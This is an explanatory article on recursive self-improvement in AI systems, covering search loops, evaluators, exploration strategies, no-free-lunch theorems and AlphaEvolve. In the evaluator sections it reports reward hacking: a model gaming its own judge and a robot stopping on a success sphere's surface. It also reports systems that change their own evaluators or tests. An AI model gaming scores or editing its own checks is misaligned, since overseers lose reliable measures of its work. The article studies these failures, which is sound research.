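# Recursive self-improvement in AI systems and the problem of choosing how to explore

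## What recursive self-improvement is and what it requires

In recursive self-improvement, an AI system improves the procedure that produces its later improvements. A chess program that gets stronger with practice learns by a fixed procedure that its designers wrote. In a recursive system the procedure also changes, so one improvement can affect how the system finds the next. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026), a survey of the field, defines recursive self-improvement by conditions that can be checked in a real system: the system takes part in modifying itself, keeps the modifications, and uses them in both its later work and its later improvement.

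In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any person could design machines cleverer still, and he called the result an "intelligence explosion". The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky later coined the term "seed AI" for a system built from the start to improve its own intelligence, including its architecture. Programmers had already tried self-improvement on a small scale. EURISKO, which Douglas Lenat described in 1983, stored its own problem-solving rules as code so that it could write, change and test new ones. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen et al., 2026) reports that EURISKO depended heavily on its user, who read the results and threw out unproductive rules by hand. Telling good rules from bad was harder than generating them, and judging changes is still the hard part of self-improvement.

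### Improving the output, the agent and the process

Most current work uses a large language model, a program that has learned to write text and code from a large amount of text. On its own, the model answers once and stops. Inside a loop with tools and memory, it becomes an agent, which can act, read the result and act again. The code around the model, called the harness, controls its prompts, memory, tools and search.

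*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) uses the example of a coding agent that receives bug reports and keeps submitting patches it has not tested. If the agent goes back and repairs one failed patch, the output is better but the agent is unchanged. If it adds a rule to its own instructions to run the tests before submitting, the agent itself is better on every later task. It could also rewrite the procedure by which it picks such rules, for example by trying each new rule on ten old bug reports before adopting it. Only this third change is recursive in the strict sense, because it improves the process that improves the agent. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a review of robotics work, draws the line in the same place, requiring that later learning use a part of the process that the system has itself revised and kept.

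Researchers use the term much more loosely than that. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reports a census of 114 experimental studies that invoke recursive self-improvement. Ninety apply the label to their own system, but only 26 of those claim that the improving process itself got better.

### The search loop

Nearly all of these systems work by search. Stripped down, the loop has four steps:

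1. The improver, the part of the system that proposes changes, takes an existing version and writes a new one. Each proposed version is a candidate.
2. The evaluator, a test or program, gives the candidate a score.
3. A promotion rule decides whether to keep it. Some systems keep only the best candidate so far, while others store many in an archive from which the search may branch again.
4. The improver makes its next proposal from whatever the loop has kept.

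In the notation of the census, round $t$ has a system $S_t$, an improver $I_t$ and a judge $J_t$. An ordinary search changes only $S_t$, so it isn't recursive, even if it runs for a long time and produces excellent software. The process becomes recursive when $I_t$ changes as well.

The four steps don't specify which earlier candidate the improver should build on, whether it should make a small repair or try something quite different, how many attempts should run at once, or when the search should stop. The rules for making these choices are the exploration strategy. People write a fixed strategy before the search and leave it unchanged, so it may stall when the problem changes. The system rewrites an adaptive strategy based on results, but judging whether a rewrite helped can take long and costly runs.

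### What the system can change

| Part | What it is | A change in the coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The numbers inside the language model that training sets | The agent trains its model further on its own successful patches |
| Harness | The prompts, memory, tools and search code around the model | It adds the rule about running tests first |
| Exploration strategy | The rules for where to search next and for how long | It stops polishing its best version and branches from an odd, weaker one |
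| Improver | The part that proposes changes to the agent or the strategy | It rewrites the code that generates its new rules |
| Evaluator | The test or program that scores candidates | It adds new tests to the suite that grades its patches |

The rows overlap in practice. The exploration strategy usually sits in the harness code, and the improver may be the same language model under a different prompt. For the top two rows, Ren and colleagues note that changes to weights are slow to make but long-lasting, while changes to the code around the model are quick and easy to undo. Changes also differ in how much of the system they affect. According to *Discovery Foundation Models* (2026), a paper on AI for scientific research, a script written for one task affects one branch of the work, a new skill can affect many tasks, and a change to the evaluator can reshape the whole system.

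Most systems change one part and keep the rest fixed. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) points out that AlphaEvolve, Google's program-discovery system, improves the programs it is looking for but keeps its own search procedure fixed. Keeping the evaluator fixed makes especially good sense, because once a system changes its own evaluator, scores from different rounds are no longer comparable, and rising scores may only mean that the grading got easier. Fourteen of the 90 studies in the census let the system change its evaluator, rubric or tests, and eight of those report no fixed outside reference to govern the changes.

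*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, July 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, mainly distinguishes between "bounded" and "open-ended" improvement. Bounded improvement is judged by a fixed, external evaluator, while open-ended loops also modify the criteria or machinery of improvement. By their count, nearly all of the literature concerns bounded improvement.

### What the loop needs

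A recursive self-improvement loop needs a part of itself that it can rewrite, useful proposals for changes, an evaluator that tracks the real aim, a memory of past attempts, gains that make the system better at improving itself, and enough computing power. It can fail if any of these is missing.

A toy experiment in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) shows why the need for a rewritable part matters and how easily faster search can be mistaken for wider ability. Each program in the experiment takes eight yes-or-no inputs and combines them through a tree of seven gates, each of which is AND, OR or XOR. The task is to set the gates so that the program reproduces a given truth table. A search that can edit all seven gates can reach 2,187 different tables, while one that can edit only the bottom four can reach 81. Lu then improved the search by having it remember the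 inputs on which earlier candidates had failed. With all seven gates open, this cut the average number of calls to the checker from 1,094 to about 10, but the set of reachable tables did not grow. The experiment did not involve a language model, so it does not show how fast real agents improve. The same logic still applies to the coding agent, which can keep adding rules for years without changing how it picks them if it cannot edit the procedure that does the picking.

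Whether proposals are useful depends mostly on the model, and selection cannot help if none of them is good. In the Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP), which Zelikman and colleagues published in 2024, an improver program first improves other programs and then receives its own code as input, while the model's weights stay fixed. *Dalek* (2026), a paper on agent design, recounts that average performance rose over the rounds when this loop used GPT-4 and fell when the same loop used weaker models. Even newer models can fall short. The July survey reports a benchmark on which skill documents written by people raised agents' pass rates by 16.2 points, while those written by language models brought no measurable gain.

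The evaluator can go wrong in two ways, and the simpler one is noise. A candidate's score is $r(c) = u(c) + e(c)$, where $u$ is its true quality and $e$ is the measurement error. Suppose the improver makes 99 proposals, all equal in true quality to the starting version. If the errors are independent and the loop accepts every candidate that beats the current best score, Chen and colleagues calculate in the census paper that it will accept about four of them on average. With normally distributed errors, the reported gain will average about 2.5 standard deviations of the noise, all of it due to luck. The expected gain on held-out tasks, which played no part in choosing the candidate, is zero. Real errors are rarely independent, so these numbers are a reference point and not a forecast, but they show why a rising score inside the loop is weak evidence of improvement.

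Bias is worse, because a held-out test may not catch it. In one experiment that the census paper recounts, a model trained against its own judge. The judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94 while the share of correct answers stayed at 0.20, and judges from other model families accepted many of the same wrong answers. In another experiment, a robot-learning loop counted a reach as successful when the arm came within a sphere around the target, and the agent learned to stop on the sphere's surface. The loop ran for 123 rounds, accepting skill changes that passed its checks, but the robot never completed the target task. Raising a measured score without achieving what the score was meant to measure is called reward hacking.

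Without memory, every round starts from nothing and the loop can repeat its failures. An agent that only revises its current answer loses its gains when the task ends. An archive of past candidates also lets the search return to one that was not the best at the time. But more memory is not always better. The July survey describes a system that saved the traces of failed attempts for later agents. The traces sped up progress on open-ended tasks, but they could also keep a capable agent from exploring beyond what the previous run had tried.

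Self-improvement is recursive only if the gains reach the improver, and often they don't. In the July survey, Chen and colleagues cite industrial training pipelines in which the model kept its learned behaviours from one campaign to the next, but the system learned nothing about how to run the next campaign. This is called "scientific amnesia".

It is also hard to tell whether the improver itself has gotten better. Suppose two versions of the coding agent, A and B, both score zero, and any improver would add 0.1 to A and 0.8 to B. If an early improver works on A and a later one works on B, the later one looks 0.7 better even though the two are equally good. Running the loop for longer does not help, because the agent and its improver change together. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* therefore treats showing that the system reuses a revised process and showing that the revised process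 works better as two separate levels of evidence.

A swap test settles whether a new improver is better than the old one. Researchers give both improvers identical copies of the same starting agent and the same budget, then compare what they produce. MetaRSI, a 2026 system, passed such a test, with the updated improver adding 7.2 points and the original 4.9. Overall, the evidence for recursive self-improvement is thin. Of the 26 studies in the census that claim a better improver, 23 report some related comparison, but only four include a swap test at a matched budget. Three of the four favoured the later improver, and STOP's result was mixed.

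Computing power limits these loops because they use it on every candidate, including the bad ones. Testing a patch takes minutes, but a loop that searches for better training methods has to train a model for each test. Perhaps that is why 73 percent of the 90 studies report a single run of their loop or do not state how many they ran. A loop's success may also come from the computing power it uses rather than from the changes it makes to itself. *Dalek* cites a comparison in which systems that rewrote their own harness did not consistently beat spending the same budget on more computation per answer. Only 37 percent of the studies in the census compare their loop with a baseline on an equal budget.

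### Which evaluators can carry a loop

The July survey puts the evaluator first among these conditions and ranks evaluators in four levels. Formal verifiers, such as proof checkers, are at the top and accept a result only if it is correct by the rules of a formal system. Tests, compilers and benchmarks come next. They are reliable but incomplete, since a wrong patch can pass every test in the suite. Below them are learned judges, which are models that grade other models' work. Their grades are only as good as their own competence, and a loop can learn to fool them. Self-assessment, meaning a model's own confidence or the agreement among its own answers, comes last. It is the easiest signal to obtain and the easiest to game. The lower levels cover more problems, since a model can rate its confidence in anything but very few problems come with a proof checker.

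Chen and colleagues claim that demonstrated self-improvement follows this order, with stronger results where the evaluator is stronger. They call this a qualitative pattern, "not a measured law". AlphaEvolve and its predecessor FunSearch, which found new mathematical constructions, both used evaluators from the top two levels. The Mirror Loop experiment is more informative because its designers intervened by adding a verification step. Without any outside check, models from three providers went through ten rounds of self-criticism, and the amount of change from one round to the next fell by 55 percent. The models were rewording their answers. When a single verification step was added in the third round, the amount of change rose again.

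Part of the pattern may reflect where researchers spend their effort, a possibility the survey raises. Answers in code and mathematics are easy to check, which makes experiments there fast and easy to publish. A strong evaluator also doesn't guarantee success. In one set of training runs that the survey cites, a model learned to write code under a genuine pass-or-fail test, and the share of problems it solved at the first attempt rose and then collapsed, sometimes almost to zero. The ordering seems believable as a statement about how far a loop can get, but much less so as a prediction about any particular system.

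The evaluator also takes the target as given. A loop with an honest, accurate evaluator can still use up its budget on a question that is no longer worth answering, a failure the survey calls "frame lock-in". Even with the right question and a perfect proof checker, checking one candidate does not determine which to try next, so the loop also needs an exploration strategy to make that choice.

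## The dilemma between fixed and adaptive exploration

A search with a budget of 100 candidates can use the next one to refine its best program so far or to try something different. Refining is exploitation, because it builds on what the search has already found. Trying something different is exploration, which usually scores worse in the short run but may lead to a better approach to refine. Every candidate takes computing time, so more exploration leaves less for exploitation.

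### Greedy, random and evolutionary search

Greedy search only exploits, because it always builds on the best candidate so far and keeps a change only if it raises the score. Suppose a scheduling program scores 60 and every small change to it lowers the score. That program is a local optimum, meaning that it beats everything close to it but isn't the best possible. A different design would start at 40 and reach 90 after a dozen repairs, but greedy search would discard it at 40, before making those repairs.

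Random search can't get trapped like this because it ignores past scores, but that also means it can't use them to improve. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, point out that the chance of randomly finding the best solution usually falls exponentially as the number of dimensions grows. In Lu's toy experiment, seven gates with three settings each gave 2,187 programs, few enough to try them all, but thirty gates would give about 206 trillion.

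Evolutionary search falls between the two. It keeps a population of candidates, picks parents with a bias towards high scores, and makes new candidates by altering one parent or combining two. Some weaker candidates survive for a while, so the design that scored 40 has a chance of being picked as a parent. Mouret and Clune report that these searches still tend to settle early on one or a few good solutions and then stop improving, even when designers add measures to keep the population varied. At the other extreme, novelty search ignores the score and selects only for behaviour unlike anything the search has produced before. It can beat score-driven search where the path to the best solution leads through bad ones, but it works poorly when the range of possible behaviours is very large.

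Mouret and Clune's MAP-Elites still scores candidates but limits which ones compete with each other. The user picks a few features that matter and divides each into ranges, which produces a grid. For robot designs, the score might be speed, and the features might be height, weight and energy use. The algorithm generates some random designs, measures each one's speed and features, and puts it in the matching cell. It then repeatedly picks a filled cell at random, makes an altered copy of the design in it, measures the copy, and places the copy in the cell that matches its features. If that cell is already filled, the algorithm keeps only the faster design. A slow, tall robot therefore survives unless a faster one lands in its cell, and its descendants may land in quite different cells.

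Mouret and Clune say that this often finds a better single solution than ordinary search, though they call their data preliminary. But the grid needs many candidates. Three features with ten ranges each make 1,000 cells, so a run of 100 candidates fills at most a tenth of them. Vassiliades and Mouret (2018) set out to reduce the number of evaluations for this reason in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*. The features also have to capture the relevant differences between candidates. If the better scheduling program differs from the old one only in ways that no feature records, the two compete for the same cell and the 40 is lost again.

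### Bandit rules

Bandit rules deal with the balance between exploration and exploitation more directly. They take their name from a gambler facing several slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", with unknown average payouts. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, analysed a rule called UCB1, which gives each option the score

$$\bar{x} + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{n}}$$

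and tries the option with the highest score next. Here $\bar{x}$ is the option's average reward so far, on a scale from 0 to 1, $n$ is the number of times the rule has tried it, and $N$ is the total number of tries across all options. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty, which shrinks as the rule tries the option more often and grows slowly while it tries the others.

Suppose a search has tried option A 40 times with an average of 0.60 and option B 10 times with an average of 0.50, so $N$ is 50. A scores $0.60 + \sqrt{2\ln 50/40}$, or about 1.04. B scores $0.50 + \sqrt{2\ln 50/10}$, or about 1.38. The rule selects B next even though its average is lower, because ten tries are weak evidence. If B's average stayed at exactly 0.50, the rule would select it 17 times in a row before going back to A.

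Auer and colleagues proved that UCB1's regret, the expected loss from not playing the best option every time, grows only with the logarithm of the number of plays. A rule that explores at random on a constant share of plays has regret proportional to that number. Take two machines that pay 0.9 and 0.6 on average. Over 100,000 plays, a rule that picks at random a tenth of the time loses about 1,500 to those random picks, while UCB1 loses at most about 308. Over 100 plays, the same formula gives UCB1 a limit of about 124, which is useless because playing the worse machine every time would lose only 30. UCB1 may still do well in a short run, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it, and searches that use language models are often this short.

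The theory also assumes that each option's average reward stays the same. In a program search, a branch gets less rewarding as the search uses up its easy improvements, and the aim is to find one excellent candidate, not a high average. Developers still use bandit rules for parts of the search. *EvoX* (Liu, Agarwal et al., 2026) reports that the program-search system ShinkaEvolve uses one to select the language model that writes the next candidate, but keeps the share of attempts that refine top solutions at a value set by hand.

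All of these are fixed strategies. UCB1 changes its choices as results come in, but nothing in the search ever changes the formula.

### Why a fixed strategy stalls

Liu and colleagues give examples in which a strategy that mostly refines existing solutions suits one task but gets stuck on another. In packing problems, where the aim is to fit shapes into a space, slightly moving a few pieces of a nearly valid arrangement can keep improving it. The other task was to assign AI models to graphics processors. Refining a rule that sends each model to the least loaded processor soon stopped helping, and further progress required treating the task as a packing problem.

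The right strategy can also change within a single run. On a signal-processing task with several competing goals, a strategy in the style of MAP-Elites improved quickly at first and then stalled. Progress resumed after the search switched to sampling candidates that made different trade-offs between the goals. The population had changed because the easy gains were gone, though the evaluator was the same. Liu and colleagues built a system that rewrites its own strategy, so they have reason to favor such examples, but anyone who has watched a search stall will find them plausible.

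Bandit experiments show the same problem on a small scale. Auer and colleagues tested several rules on seven sets of slot machines, averaging the results over 100 runs of 100,000 plays each. One rule followed a fixed schedule, exploring at random less and less often at a rate set by a single number. When that number was tuned to the set of machines, the rule almost always beat the others. But no single value worked reasonably well on all seven sets, and a badly chosen one quickly ruined the results.

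### What the no-free-lunch theorems show

There is a famous mathematical argument that no strategy can be best everywhere. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that any two search algorithms perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems. Write $f$ for a problem, $a_1$ and $a_2$ for two algorithms, and $d_m^y$ for the sequence of scores an algorithm has seen after testing $m$ different candidates. Then

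$$\sum_f P(d_m^y \mid f, m, a_1) = \sum_f P(d_m^y \mid f, m, a_2).$$

A small example shows why. Suppose a bug has three possible patches, each of which either works or doesn't, which makes eight possible problems. Whichever patch a rule tries first works in four of the eight. In the other four, whichever patch it tries second works in two. So every rule finds a working patch within two tries in six of the eight problems. Using the first result to choose the second patch makes no difference, because across all eight problems that result carries no information about the other patches.

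Real problems are not a uniform draw from all possible ones, so the theorem doesn't show that all strategies are equally good in practice, although people often read it that way. In real problems, for instance, similar programs tend to get similar scores, but most of the problems in Wolpert and Macready's average have no such pattern. In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint give the exact condition for all strategies to be equally good on average over a finite set of problems: the problems must all be equally likely, and shuffling the scores among the candidates must always produce another problem in the set. They argue that the kinds of problem people care about are unlikely to meet this condition. For functions on the real numbers, *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) finds no such theorems except in a few extreme cases.

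But the fact that real problems have structure, with some more likely than others, doesn't by itself favour any particular algorithm, as Wolpert (2020) insists in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*. An algorithm does well to the degree that it matches the problems it meets, so its designer has to know something about their structure and build that in. Wolpert and Macready therefore warn that results on a few sample problems are a poor guide to other problems. Papers on self-improving search mostly report results of this kind.

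The theorems are sometimes used as an argument for adaptive strategies, and I think most uses of that sort get them wrong.

Wolpert and Macready define an algorithm as any rule that takes the candidates tried so far, with their scores, and returns the next candidate to try. A strategy that rewrites itself halfway through fits this definition, so the equality covers it too. A second theorem extends the result to problems that change during the search, averaged over all the ways they could change. Adapting therefore helps only if the change follows a pattern that the adaptive rule can detect.

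Two further theorems in the same paper concern the most natural way to adapt, which is to run two algorithms for a while and continue with whichever has done better. They show that on any single problem, averaged over all pairs of algorithms, this works no better than continuing with the one that has done worse. The average includes a vast number of algorithms nobody would write, and Wolpert concedes that it is hard to construct problems on which choosing the worse performer wins. Still, switching to what has worked lately relies on it continuing to work, which it may not do when a search has just used up its easy gains.

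### The case for leaving the strategy alone

A fixed strategy is chosen before the search starts, so the whole budget goes to candidates. The people running it also know in advance how many attempts will run at once and when the search will stop, and if something goes wrong, they have one unchanging set of rules to inspect. An adaptive strategy requires scoring strategies as well as candidates, and the system can game this second score. If the second score counts improvements, for example, a strategy can do well by producing many tiny ones.

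Fixed strategies also make runs comparable. If two runs use the same strategy but different language models, a consistent difference in their results comes from the models. The source of a difference is much harder to identify when the system rewrites its strategy during each run.

A good fixed strategy can also contain a lot of knowledge. Wolpert and Macready give the example of the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a set of cities. Over many years, researchers have developed algorithms that fit the versions of the problem they care about. They adapted these algorithms slowly, over many earlier problems, and that work isn't counted in the resources used by any later search.

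### What adapting costs

A candidate gets its score as soon as the evaluator has run, but a strategy affects a whole sequence of candidates, so it can be judged only over many steps, as Liu and colleagues point out. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the resulting dilemma in *Dream-RSI*. Fixed strategies fail to adapt as search spaces grow, while adapting during a search means exploring a vast space of strategies using feedback that arrives late and takes many resources to obtain.

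The number of candidates needed grows quickly. Suppose that judging a strategy takes a run of 100 candidates. One run may be lucky, so a fair test might use three runs per strategy, or 300 candidates. Comparing 20 strategies this way takes 6,000. Finding the best of 20 improvers, each of which has to compare 20 strategies to do its work, takes 360,000 if each improver is also tested three times. Each further level multiplies the total by 60.

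| What the search has to choose | Candidates to test | Time at ten minutes each, one after another |
|---|---|---|
| The best candidate, under one strategy | 100 | 17 hours |
| The best of 20 strategies | 6,000 | 42 days |
| The best of 20 improvers of strategies | 360,000 | about 7 years |
| The best of 20 ways to improve the improver | 21.6 million | about 411 years |

Running the tests in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the computing cost, which can be large even without nesting. Zheng and colleagues left out the comparison with a fixed strategy in one experiment because another full search would have cost an estimated $100,000 or more.

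Three repeats are also too few. Suppose the final scores of repeated runs are normally distributed, and one strategy is truly better than another by half a standard deviation. With three runs each, the worse strategy will come out ahead about 27 percent of the time. Getting that down to 5 percent takes about 22 runs each, which raises the number of candidates needed to compare 20 strategies from 6,000 to 44,000. And if all 20 strategies are equally good, the apparent winner after three runs each will look about one standard deviation better than average.

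Testing strategies one after another within a single search takes far less compute, but each strategy then starts from a different population, so their gains aren't comparable. The same problem arises when improvers work on different agents.

There are also far too many strategies to test them all. If a strategy distinguishes only ten situations, such as "no improvement in the last 20 tries", and in each one picks one of three ways to choose a parent and one of three kinds of change, there are about 3.5 billion possible strategies. Real systems write their strategies as code, so the number of possibilities has no practical limit. A language model helps because it can propose sensible strategies instead of random ones, but the system still has to test which of them work.

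Whether comparing strategies is worthwhile depends largely on how often the winning one gets used. If a comparison uses 6,000 candidates and the winning strategy saves 30 candidates in every run of 100, it takes 200 runs to break even. That makes sense for a company that runs searches all day, but not usually for somebody with a single problem. The exception is when the old strategy would never have found the solution, since no saving in candidates makes up for failing to solve the problem.

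### What adapts the adapter?

A system that rewrites its strategy when progress stalls needs rules for what counts as stalling, how long to test a new strategy, and which old strategies to learn from. These rules can be wrong for the problem, just as the original strategy could. A second system could adapt them, but it would have fixed rules of its own. This is the regress of levels, and the arithmetic in the table shows why adding levels alone achieves little.

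Most designers stop after one or two levels and leave the top one fixed. This may be less limiting than fixing a single strategy, because a rule for changing strategies may suit many more problems than any one strategy does. Only tests on new problems can show whether it does.

Another answer is to let the system edit every level, including the part that does the editing, as Hyperagents does. An older version of this idea is Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that may rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. In the speculative paper *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension*, Hegelich, Prenkaj and colleagues (2026) observe that the Gödel machine merges all the levels into one but remains bound to the axioms it started with, since every proof depends on them.

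If a system can edit every part of itself, it doesn't need a separate editor at each level, but it still has starting assumptions, and it still takes work to find out whether an edit helped. In Wolpert and Macready's terms, a tower of adapters is a single rule for choosing the next candidate from past results, however many levels it has. It does well if the tower as a whole fits the problems it is given.

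### What no strategy can find

Even a perfect strategy can find only what the system can express. When Lu's search could edit only the bottom four gates, no strategy could have reached the missing truth tables.

In *Beyond Fixed Representations*, Cao and Yang (2026) argue that nearly all current AI systems work under a limit of this kind. People supply the test for success and the language in which the system writes its solutions, and the system searches within them. They call the difficulty of inventing new basic concepts the "vocabulary gap". In their account, a new concept must shorten the solutions to a family of tasks by more than the length of its own definition, and it must let the search solve some tasks that it previously could not solve within its budget.

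Both are easy to see in programming. If ten programs each contain the same 20-line sorting routine, defining it once and calling it by name cuts 200 lines to 30. The effect on search is larger. Suppose a solution takes eight steps and each step is one of ten instructions, which gives 100 million possible sequences. If five of those steps are turned into a single named routine, the solution becomes four steps drawn from eleven instructions, and there are only 14,641 sequences to try. A blind search limited to 20,000 attempts could try all of them, but it would almost certainly fail to find the solution among the original 100 million.

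This example also shows two limits that are easily confused. The search restricted to four gates can never produce the missing tables, whereas the eight-step program is in its search space but the search has no realistic chance of reaching it. Systems that write code in a general-purpose language mostly face the second limit, because such a language can express any program. For these systems, the boundary between searching a space and changing it is blurry, because a language model that writes a useful new function has slightly extended its own vocabulary.

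Cao and Yang accept a bounded version of this. DreamCoder, a program-writing system, solves tasks, turns recurring fragments of its solutions into library functions, and uses the larger library on later tasks. They rank systems on four levels, from L0 to L3, and place DreamCoder at L2. AlphaEvolve is at L1, which covers systems that improve candidates in a loop while the language and the evaluator stay fixed. They place no system at L3, where a system would invent its own concepts and revise its own standards. They argue for this ranking without experiments, and they did not test their claim that no current system could invent the concept of number without having learned any mathematics.

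Cao and Yang's second gap, the "verifier gap", bears more directly on exploration. A new concept may have no value under the current evaluator and prove useful only after later work has used it. A greedy search would delete such a concept at once. An archive might keep it, and Cao and Yang suggest something similar, a population of explorers that keeps apparently useless ideas long enough for a use to emerge. But an archive that keeps everything soon fills with ideas that really are useless, and the strategy then has to choose which ideas to retry without a score to guide it.

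## AlphaEvolve: discovery under a fixed exploration strategy

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, is the strongest case for writing an exploration strategy in advance. It has produced new mathematics and faster software without changing the rules its designers wrote for choosing what to build on.

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced AlphaEvolve's forerunner, FunSearch, which paired a pretrained language model with an automatic evaluator. FunSearch rewrote a single Python function of 10 to 20 lines, needed millions of samples from the model, and could use only evaluators that finished within 20 minutes on one processor. According to *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), the newer system edits files of hundreds of lines in any programming language, needs only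 thousands of samples, and can spend hours evaluating a candidate. FunSearch also gained nothing from larger language models, whereas AlphaEvolve works better as its model improves, so it could in principle improve its own search by helping to build better models.

### How the search works

The user supplies an evaluator and a starting program, and marks the blocks of code that AlphaEvolve may change. The starting program can be crude as long as it runs. The system then repeats five steps:

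1. The program database, which is AlphaEvolve's archive, supplies a parent program and several others as inspiration.
2. A prompt builder combines these programs and their scores with any background the user has provided, such as equations or research papers.
3. A language model proposes changes, each consisting of the exact code to remove and the code to put in its place.
4. The system applies the changes, and the evaluator runs the new program and returns one or more scores.
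5. The new program and its scores go into the database.

Many copies of this cycle run at once. In the 2025 experiments, a fast model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, produced candidates quickly, and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro contributed occasional better ones. To save computing time, the evaluator can start with easy tests and continue only with the candidates that pass, each of which may use around 100 hours of computing.

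The database selects parents using ideas from MAP-Elites and "island" models, in which several populations evolve largely apart so that one early success doesn't take over all of them. Scoring candidates on several measures also helps keep them varied. Novikov and colleagues found that this often improved results even when they cared about only one measure, perhaps because programs that do well on different measures work in different ways.

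The evaluator, the language models' weights and the rule for choosing parents stay fixed during a run. However, the language model can also write instructions for its own prompts, which AlphaEvolve evolves in a separate database. These instructions influence what kind of change the model tries, so a small part of the exploration strategy does adapt.

Novikov and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve's main components by removing them one at a time on a matrix-multiplication task, averaging three runs for each version. Results got clearly worse when they removed the evolved instructions, the background in the prompt, or evolution itself (so that the model received the same starting program every time). None of these tests compared one exploration strategy with another, so they don't show that AlphaEvolve's rule for choosing parents is a good one. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*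 (2026) gives a less favourable assessment of code evolution.

### The mathematical results

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices, which are square grids of numbers. The schoolbook method takes 64 multiplications. Volker Strassen published a method in 1969 that reduces this to 49, and AlphaEvolve found one that needs 48 when the entries are complex numbers. Procedures with fewer than 49 already existed, but they either worked only in a number system with two elements or could not be applied recursively to larger matrices. A recursive method treats a large matrix as a 4-by-4 grid of smaller ones, so the saving compounds at each level. Multiplying 1,024-by-1,024 matrices takes five levels, and $(48/49)^5$ is about 0.90, so AlphaEvolve's method uses about 10 percent fewer multiplications than Strassen's.

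AlphaEvolve searched for the 48-step method indirectly, by rewriting a standard optimisation program that looks for such methods. Over 15 successive changes, it altered how the program starts, how much random noise it adds and what it penalises. The resulting programs found methods with fewer steps than the best known for 14 matrix sizes, although for some sizes the researchers got better results by putting their own ideas into the starting program.

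Novikov and colleagues also tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems from several branches of mathematics. It matched the best known construction on about 75 percent of them and beat it on about 20 percent. Some of the gains are tiny. In 11 dimensions, it fitted 593 spheres around a central one of the same size, one more than the previous record. On a problem that Paul Erdős posed about overlapping sets of numbers, it lowered the best upper bound from 0.380926 to 0.380924. These are still real results, because anyone can check a construction without trusting the search that found it.

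For many of these problems, each candidate was a search program. It received the best construction so far and a time limit, for example 1,000 seconds, and was scored on how good a construction it could reach from there. Early programs made large improvements to crude constructions, while later ones specialised in fine-tuning. The outer strategy stayed fixed, but the search programs it produced changed as the constructions improved, which addresses the worry that fixed strategies stall.

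*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) calls this "a new form of recursion". It isn't recursive self-improvement in the strict sense, because the evolved programs search for better arrangements of spheres, not better ways to run AlphaEvolve.

### The gains in Google's own computing

Google's data centres have to assign a constant stream of jobs to machines. A machine with no free memory can't take another job, even if most of its processors are idle. AlphaEvolve evolved the function that ranks the available machines for each job. If the job would use a share $c$ of a machine's free processor capacity and a share $m$ of its free memory, the function gives the machine the score

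$$-\left(c + m + \frac{m}{c} + \frac{c}{m}\right)$$

and the scheduler, other considerations aside, picks the machine with the highest score. A machine on which the job would take half of each scores $-3$. One on which it would take 10 percent of the processor capacity and 90 percent of the memory scores about $-10.1$, so the scheduler avoids leaving that machine with plenty of processing power and almost no memory.

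Novikov and colleagues tested the function on recent workloads that the search had not used, and Google then deployed it across all its data centres. Measurements after deployment showed that it recovered an average of 0.7 percent of Google's computing resources. The figure comes from Google, but a held-out test followed by measurements in use is better evidence than most papers on self-improving systems offer.

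The second application was a kernel, a small piece of heavily used code, that multiplies matrices during Gemini's training. To run fast, it has to cut large multiplications into blocks that suit the chip. AlphaEvolve searched for a rule that chooses the block sizes, using half of the matrix shapes Google's engineers had collected and keeping the other half for testing. The work took days instead of months. The new rule made the kernel 23 percent faster on average than it was with the rule experts had written, and cut Gemini's total training time by 1 percent.

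AlphaEvolve also sped up the attention kernel of one large model by 32 percent and removed unnecessary bits from a circuit in Google's AI chips. The circuit result is less impressive than it sounds, since the tools Google uses later in the design process independently found the same redundancy.

### The loop through Gemini's training

Gemini writes AlphaEvolve's proposals, and AlphaEvolve's kernel rule speeds up Gemini's training, so the system's output indirectly affects its own improver. The rule changes how the chip divides up a multiplication but not the answer, so the same training run produces essentially the same model a little sooner. This makes the next Gemini better at writing proposals only if Google uses the saved time for something useful, such as more training. People also chose the kernel, deployed the rule and decided what the next model would be.

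The effect is small: a 100-day training run would finish one day earlier. Since a 23 percent speedup of the kernel saves only 1 percent overall, the kernel must take up about a twentieth of the training time, and even a kernel that ran instantly would save only about five days. Further gains have to come from other parts of the training code. Ten successive savings of 1 percent would shorten the run to about 90 days.

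The loop is also slow. Novikov and colleagues describe the gains as moderate and the feedback loops as "on the order of months". If each round took six months, those ten savings would take five years. The loop would accelerate only if later rounds brought larger gains or arrived faster, and one round gives no evidence of either. Novikov and colleagues suggest a more direct route, training the next models to reproduce what the current ones achieve with AlphaEvolve's help.

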